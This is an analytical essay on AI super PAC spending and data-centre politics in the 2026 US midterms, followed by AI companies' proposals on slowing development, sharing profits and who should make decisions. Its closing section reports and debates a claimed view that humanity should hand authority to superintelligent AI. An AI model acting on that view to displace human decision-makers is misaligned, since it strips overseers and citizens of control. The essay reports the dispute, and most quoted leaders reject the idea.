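In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no national standard to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. But the order can't overturn state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

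The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, was still asking for a single national standard in the autumn of 2026. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's money as a way to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate in November, according to *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026). A law pre-empting state rules will therefore need Democratic votes, and probably Trump's signature.

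### Two networks, both with AI money

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The details below come mainly from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

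| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

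Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First followed some months later to counter it. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the group doesn't spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its other work can ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

So the people who fund and run AI companies paid for both sides. The networks' fight was mostly among insiders over regulation, rather than between the AI industry and voters. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to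 The Intercept's request for comment.

Molly White, a writer who tracks this spending, counted $79 million from AI super PACs of all kinds in 68 House and Senate seats (*A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026). She classed $50.2 million as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans, but she appears to count money spent in a Democratic primary as helping Democrats even when it pays for attacks on one of them. Without the $21 million to $23 million that the two networks spent on a single Democratic primary in New York, the totals for the two parties are almost equal.

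AI super PACs also accounted for less than 1% of the cost of the midterms, which was nearly $12 billion according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026). Elon Musk gave more than $400 million, about five times as much as all the AI super PACs combined.

### Adverts that avoided AI

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on TV and digital adverts that largely avoided AI.

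The networks may have avoided the subject of AI because they knew it was unpopular. That would count against the premise that insiders don't realise how the public feels, at least for the strategists they hired. But it doesn't explain why Public First avoided the subject too, since it could have campaigned for stronger regulation, which is popular. Its strategists probably thought that AI mattered too little to voters.

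The networks may also have been copying a method that had worked. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict regulation and help those who might not. Such a super PAC wants politicians to know why it is spending, but voters don't need to know, so it can use whichever advert works best.

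Other groups did put AI in their adverts. Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI in four states.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive House primary of 2026 was the Democratic one in New York's 12th district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Sataua. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher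 in June.

Leading the Future got the result it had paid for, but it may not have gained much, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Both candidates wanted to do something about AI, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation. It also doesn't show that money decided the race, because the network that spent nearly twice as much backed the loser.

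The spending could still have worked as a threat. A state legislator considering an AI law now knows that if she later runs for Congress, one super PAC might spend $8 million against her, though another might spend $15 million supporting her. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is the opposite of what a network that keeps AI out of its adverts would want.

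The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, two fifths of it on the Bores race, and much less on the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in cash. WIRED put its final general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and Stan reports that just over $20 million was left at the end. Sledge found that 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

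Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is almost exactly what Wiblin predicted, though Claypool opposes the super PACs and was guessing at their motives. The networks had other reasons to hold back. Primaries in safe seats attract fewer voters than general elections and usually decide who goes to Congress, so a donor can get more for the same money. By October, polls showed Republicans in trouble even in conservative states, so a network that wanted allies in the next Congress had good reason not to help many of them. Still, Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

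### "Data Center Darline"

The AI groups' largest general-election loss was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, only in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers."

American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million to help her, by Sataua's count. White puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million and Newsweek at $4.5 million. Some of the money paid for adverts in her primary runoff. Super PACs can't give to candidates, so none of it should have gone to her campaign, though several reports describe her as receiving it.

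Democrats made the spending part of their case against her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) described an advert by Government That Works PAC, which supports Democratic Senate candidates. The advert's narrator said that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" to avoid regulation, and that Washington insiders had picked her for the job. A New York Times/Siena poll in late October had the candidates tied at 48%. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

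The size of the swing in South Carolina doesn't show that Graham lost her seat because of data centres. Trump had won the state by about 18 points in 2024, so Andrews's margin of 4.4 points means a swing of about 22. Democrats gained 21.0 points in the Kansas Senate race and 25.5 in the Texas one, according to The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026), published by a Democratic group about candidates it had supported. AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the Republican who lost in Kansas.

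In the House race in South Carolina's 1st district, the swing was only 14.1 points. If The Bench measured both swings the same way, Andrews gained about eight points more across the state than another Democrat did in one part of it, which suggests that something specific to Graham's race affected the result. Andrews's attacks over data centres could be the reason. But Graham was also new to the job and had needed a runoff to win the nomination, and some of Lindsey Graham's old supporters may not have known her.

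Andrews, too, ran on more than data centres. In a statement to Newsweek, she said people wanted a senator who would lower their costs, end the war, stand up to data centres and special interests, and fix health care.

### The record in competitive races

Many headlines after the election grouped AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

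Cryptocurrency super PACs account for most of these totals. They spent $170.5 million of the $250 million, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio, where they failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. That race accounts for most of the money spent on the losing side. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) covers the cryptocurrency spending separately, and that spending shouldn't count as evidence about AI.

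The next table therefore shows only AI money. It covers 11 general-election contests that White or Sataua treated as competitive, and includes the groups' primary spending on the same candidates. Where a group attacked a candidate, the table names the opponent it helped.

| Contest | Spender | AI money | Candidate helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Graham (R) | Lost |
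| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1.0 million | Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000 | Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 | Marques (R) | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Singer (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Davis (D) | Won |
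| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 | Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 | Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Hinson (R) | Lost |
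| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Marshall (R) | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Its advert in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would try to regulate it for their own benefit. You Can Push Back gets its funding from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, but it works mainly for AI regulation.

About $9.8 million of the $12.5 million in the table went to losing candidates, so AI money did badly in competitive races even without counting cryptocurrency money. The candidates' party predicts the results far better than their backers' views on AI do. Nine of the ten Republicans lost, and all three Democrats won. The one Republican who won, Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, faced an independent rather than a Democrat. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, backed Republicans who lost in Alabama and Florida.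 In Florida's 25th district, its candidate lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. If voters had been punishing candidates for their backers' views on AI, Public First's candidate should have won that race, though few voters can have known who the backers were.

The table also leaves out nearly all the safe seats, which the super PACs include when they count their wins. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and ten of the 18 competitive ones. The AI super PACs had a similar record. They won all their safe races, but in the other races they spent most of their money on candidates who lost.

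Public First called the result a "crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It was in effect counting its rival's defeats as victories, although most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races had lost, including some Public First had backed. Because the networks had opposing aims, any combined win rate for AI money is nearly meaningless. White notes that the other AI super PACs probably didn't count Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado as theirs too.

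### Democrats' adverts about technology

Unlike the AI super PACs, Democratic candidates talked about technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, found in *The AI Election* (2026) that adverts about technology ran in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and the end of October. It counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns that used them, and estimated that the adverts cost $60 million in all. It says Democrats and their allies ran only two adverts that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024.

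Tech Oversight searched the captions of broadcast adverts and the public advertising libraries of Google and Meta, then checked each match. This method misses adverts on streaming services and some stations, so the true number is probably higher. But the search terms included "surveillance", "online safety" and "tech giants" as well as "data centers", so an advert about protecting children on social media would count even if it never mentioned AI. Tech Oversight also counted any campaign that ran at least one matching advert, however many it ran on other subjects.

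Newsweek put Democratic spending on adverts against data centres alone at $140 million, more than twice Tech Oversight's figure for a wider subject. Either at least one estimate is badly wrong, or they cover different periods and groups. Both sums are around 1% of the election's cost.

The change since 2024 is still striking. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the more than one hundred that campaigned on data centres must have had good evidence that the message worked. That inference is fair, but Tech Oversight is openly partisan and publishes no test results. Campaigns may also have taken up data centres because other Democrats had.

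Most of the adverts presented technology as a matter of money or corruption. In Alaska, Mary Peltola said technology companies' data centres were raising people's bills. In Ohio, Brown accused his opponent, Jon Husted, of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. These complaints come closer to what Sun calls AI populism, and have little to do with loneliness, lost skills or machines that escape human control.

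### Whether voters punished AI

After the election, several writers credited the backlash against AI with part of the Democrats' success. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) went further, saying the lawmakers most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose.

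Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On the day after the election, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost so far, or 87%, were boosters. This doesn't show whether voters punished them for being boosters, because Newsweek didn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 87% of all House Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if voters had ignored AI. Newsweek did find that congressional Republicans on average leaned towards the booster side on data centres.

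Newsweek's Senate figures are no stronger. It wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. One of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for the Senate. The other was Husted. A few days earlier, Rouhandeh had written in the same magazine that Husted had a mixed record on data centres. He had welcomed them as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid improvements they need. If voters were punishing support for data centres, he lost despite changing his position.

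Polls of voters are more useful evidence, but they are mixed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, though not the most important one. That is a large share for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. It suggests that AI, or at least data centres, had become more salient since June, when only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. But the two results are not directly comparable, because voters can call more than two issues a major factor.

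When pollsters asked voters to name the single most important issue, they chose issues other than AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* that economic matters were also the top concern in NBC's exit polls, and that voters preferred the Democrats on these and on nearly everything else. That broad advantage can explain the Democrats' win without AI.

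CBS News also wrote that opposition to data centres had benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But most opponents could have voted Democratic even if data centres changed nobody's vote. Suppose that, for other reasons, 53 of 100 voters choose Democrats and 47 choose Republicans. If 85% of the Democratic voters and 60% of the Republican ones oppose a data centre nearby, there are about 73 opponents, of whom 45, or 62%, vote Democratic. In reality, most Republican voters opposed a local data centre and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. This suggests that the issue seldom overrode party loyalty, though a few changed votes could decide a close race.

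The usual pattern of midterm elections explains much of the rest. Since the Second World War, the president's party has lost House seats in every midterm except those of 1998 and 2002. Tech Oversight itself notes that Democrats gained 41 House seats in 2018, in Trump's first term, after campaigning on health insurance. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that NBC projected Democrats would hold at least 258 seats after the 2026 election. They had won 215 in 2024, so this would be a gain of about 43, close to their gain in 2018, when hardly anyone was talking about AI. The Senate results were much more unusual. Democrats took at least seven seats from Republicans, but some of those were in states where AI played little visible part.

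Like AI's backers, other rich donors did badly. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reported that Musk's candidate in Texas lost, as did two billionaires who had run for office themselves.

AI may still have had an effect. The cost of living and data centres overlap as explanations if voters believe the claim in the adverts that data centres raise their electricity bills. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", and gave data centres as his example of both. Data centres may have made the Democrats' complaint about prices more convincing by giving people something to blame. Trump may have helped the Democrats by defending data centres so loudly. In August he wrote that communities should reject them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

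AI probably added to a Democratic victory that would have happened anyway, and perhaps decided a few close races. The ballot measures on data centres are much stronger evidence of what voters think, because people were voting only on data centres. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Gardner (2026) also distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions. Gardner writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation and so has the opposite bias to Tech Oversight.

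In Wiblin's terms, candidates chose to talk about AI in 2026, but most voters didn't say it decided their vote. The AI issue voters did respond to was data centres, which surveys of the gap between insiders and the public barely cover.

### What the winners want to do

Most of the winners take office only in January 2027, so more is known about their plans than about how they will vote. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, has the boldest plans. Before the election, he called AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. According to Curi, he wants to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Musk and Alliance for a Better Future both supported his opponent. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can campaign openly on AI in a competitive state and win, though Democrats who said far less about AI also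 won in places that were harder for the party.

Rutinel, who won in Colorado, sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. Federal pre-emption could cancel a state law like this one, so he has an obvious reason to oppose a national standard weaker than his own bill.

The Democrats who attacked data centres are harder to predict. Andrews promised to stand up to them, and Brown attacked the money Ohio had given their owners. A senator could act on both positions by voting to end tax breaks for data centres and make them pay for their own power. The same senator could still vote either way on a bill that stops states from regulating the AI models that run inside them.

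## Three proposals from AI companies and how they were received

AI companies made three proposals to a worried public in 2026. Their leaders called for slower development, and OpenAI and Anthropic each set out ways to share AI's profits. In November, the companies quarreled publicly over a third proposal, to let AI make some of the decisions that people make now.

### Slower development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-step plan for building AI more carefully. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access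 badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting them in.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed greater caution. Other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

Like these company leaders, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast (64% in an AP-NORC poll in October), but people can mean different things by "too fast". Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who took part in that poll, pictured self-driving trucks running on his local motorway day and night. Slowing the next generation of AI models would do little for him if today's models can already drive the truck. Amodei's plan mainly addresses the fear that AI will escape human control. But he said in November that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI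 to limit the disruption to jobs, which is closer to Theusch's complaint.

President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within days. At his golf resort in Ireland, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He then called AI's risks a hoax and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

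An argument about China lay behind the insults. Garekar (2026) explained in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead. His allies called the executives' fears overblown or self-serving, and Congress was divided. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, however, said in an interview reported by Fortune that she couldn't see why Americans had to build AI just because China was building it, instead of being "more humane about it".

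The Trump administration nevertheless took up parts of the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### A delay of six weeks

Amodei published the second essay on 30 November. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He proposed legislation with five elements:

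- companies would have to assess their models' risks
- models would undergo testing and auditing
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with little human involvement
- developers would pace the most advanced models

The speed limit would restrict something Anthropic already partly does. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September and speeds up development of the next model.

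Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

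The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, gave a median estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

Competition can shrink the benefit of a six-week delay to three days. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first model able to design a certain weapon on 1 June, and a rival would have built one on 4 June. If Anthropic finishes six weeks late, the rival still finishes on 4 June, so the world gains three days. If the rival would have been first anyway, the world gains nothing. The world gains the full six weeks only if other companies delay too.

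Amodei answers that other companies do follow, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's agreement to admit evaluators fits this account, though OpenAI had its own reasons to want to look responsible that autumn. A company also gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by letting a competitor get ahead.

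Trump, Amodei and Lifland disagree about slowing down largely because they disagree about China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, so Trump's objection has some force if China doesn't slow down as well. Lifland agrees that the lead is short, but he thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than any lead allows. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

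Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, and the case for a short delay depends on that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Most Americans may be closer to Amodei than to Lifland on this, since CBS News found in September that they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

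### Whether it earned trust

Agreeing with the public about the speed of AI development doesn't seem to have won AI companies much trust, though the evidence is thin. Pew found widespread distrust of the companies in 2024, and repeating its question would show whether the calls for a slowdown had any effect. AP-NORC's result on speed can't show this, since distrust of the companies may be why some people think AI is moving too fast.

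Public reactions that autumn were not encouraging. After the executives' call, Stewart still described Trump's policy as letting the companies "do whatever they want". She was criticising the president rather than Amodei, but she evidently didn't expect the companies to restrain themselves. In November, almost every town that voted on data centres voted against them.

An executive who says that AI is dangerous and that his company will keep building it also invites the question of why he doesn't stop. Amodei's reply is that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so a careful company at the front reduces the overall risk. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. People who accept his premise may admire him for slowing down at all, but others will hear an excuse. The researchers Sun interviewed justified their own work in much the same way, so insiders probably find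 the argument more persuasive than people who have never worked in the field do.

Actions that require a company to give something up should be more convincing than essays. A six-week delay sets a company back in a close race, and Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Embedded evaluators could do more to persuade people over time, because those who distrust Anthropic would no longer have to rely on its own account of its safety. But the evaluators would need to be free to publish what they found, and the public would need to trust them.

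### Shares in the profits

In April 2026, OpenAI addressed people's fear for their livelihoods in a paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", which Altman compared to the New Deal. The company described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in a short announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and asked for responses. By June it had received more than 400. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

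The main economic proposals were these:

- **A public wealth fund.** The fund would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no shares.
- **Taxes on capital.** Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's suggestions of higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on lasting profits from AI, and perhaps taxes "related to automated labor". The reasoning is that if AI does more of the work, governments can't depend as heavily on taxing wages.
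- **Help for workers.** OpenAI proposed retraining, stronger safety nets and trials of a four-day week without a cut in pay.
- **Access to AI.** According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that people need AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity.

Over the following months, proposals for public ownership became more specific. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans a stake in them. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% stake. No legal mechanism existed for either plan. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

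In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic said the fund could give to charities or directly to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI makes unstable. A month later, the company's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial share price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

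These sums are small for a country, though they would be enormous for a charity. The table divides three possible stakes among about 340 million Americans, assuming a fund keeps the shares and earns 4% a year on them.

| Stake | Value | Per American | Income per American each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 50% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $425 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
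| 5% of Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $221 | $9 |

None of these incomes would be enough to live on, but a fund could pay only people who had lost their jobs. The $3 billion a year from Anthropic's stake would give 100,000 of them $30,000 each. The companies' shares might also be worth far more if AI replaced much of the workforce, so a public stake would work a little like insurance, paying out most when wages had fallen. That is a fairly good argument for taking shares early, but it fails if the profits go to companies in which the public has no stake, or if competition keeps AI so cheap that nobody makes large profits from it.

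### What the critics said

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions to OpenAI's paper from people who work on AI policy, several of whom liked parts of it. Lucia Velasco, a senior economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed that governments were behind, but pointed out that no one had a greater interest in the outcome than OpenAI. Soribel Feliz, who had advised the Senate on AI, said that participants in nine Senate forums had already made the same points in 2023 and 2024. She did not think the ideas were wrong, but she thought OpenAI had named solutions without building ways to carry them out.

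Other objections concerned OpenAI's commercial interest. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports that Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial". For instance, OpenAI asked policymakers to help workers start AI businesses, but did not specify a role for governments or a source of funding. It also linked subsidised AI for poorer communities to faster expansion of energy infrastructure, of which OpenAI is one of the largest users. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, preferred that expansion to a moratorium on data centres, but doubted that the government could distribute billions of dollars for everyone's benefit. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was more favourable, describing the paper as more visionary than anything governments had produced.

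Anthropic's fund was criticized for a different reason, the company's control over it. The fund is a limited-liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that such a company can give money to individuals as well as charities. Unlike a foundation, it doesn't have to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, and it has to disclose less. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, said the announcement was more a plan to act later than an action now.

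The two companies' plans differ most in who would decide where the money goes. A national wealth fund could give people a legal right to a payment, and they could vote against politicians who cut it. Anthropic would decide where the money in its own fund goes. This difference may not matter much to someone who mainly needs money for rent. But people who object to the power of AI's billionaires, as in what Sun calls AI populism, would still depend on those billionaires' generosity.

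### What money can replace

Polls give some support to a plan based on money and jobs. *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, by the Washington think tank Searchlight, reports that unemployment was Americans' greatest anxiety about AI in Searchlight's own polling. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public favoured both a universal basic income and a government job guarantee. These are close to the help OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind, though neither is the same as a wealth fund.

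Searchlight also argues for expanding help for all unemployed workers, not only those who can prove they lost their jobs to AI. Such proof would often be impossible. If a firm dismisses a bookkeeper because its sales fell when a competitor used AI, she has lost her job to AI even if she never worked with it.

People fear losing more than income, though. The worried Americans who answered Pew's open question named dependence on AI and weaker thinking more often than jobs. A payment would not help a child who has never learned to write an essay. Retraining helps adults move from one skill to another, but this child has no first skill to build on. A four-day week might at least help with the fear of losing human contact, if people spent the extra time with friends.

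One of OpenAI's proposals, to treat access to AI as a necessity like literacy, could even make the loss of skills worse. The proposal makes sense if AI mainly empowers people, because anyone without it would fall behind. But the schoolteacher in Pew's survey, who feared that her pupils would leave all the difficult work to AI, would hardly welcome a national effort to give them more of it. OpenAI responded to many people's fears about work with a package that includes something other people fear. A gap in priorities makes this kind of mistake likely.

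Even on work, people may want to keep their jobs rather than be compensated for losing them. Theusch would probably prefer to keep driving his truck, though some of those who told AP-NORC that the government should protect workers may want payments after the jobs are gone.

### Who should make decisions

On 25 November 2026 Axios published "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once it is safe to do so. The sources were anonymous people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Outsiders cannot check how many employees hold this view, and Anthropic has not announced it as a policy.

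Mills also quoted Amodei's past remarks. In February he told The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving humans orders, and described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources, perhaps according to values derived from those of humans. But he had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

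The reasoning behind the first remark is that refusing to hand over a decision becomes irrational, or even wrong, once AI is demonstrably better at it. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, for example, a country that insists on human drivers is choosing more deaths. The same argument could apply to diagnosing cancer or preventing disasters.

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. However, he thought it was often desirable to let AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

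An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, but The Straits Times noted that he did not address the past remarks that Axios had quoted. His denial also concerned his own opinion, so some of his employees may still hold the views Axios attributed to them.

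The other companies' leaders took the popular side. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. If Ball is right, Axios was describing a widespread expectation among these insiders, not a goal they all share.

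Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He thought they repeated slogans about human control while building the same products as everybody else. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. Castro also thought the executives were closer in practice than their rhetoric suggested. They all sell AI that does more and more work without supervision and say that humans should stay in charge.

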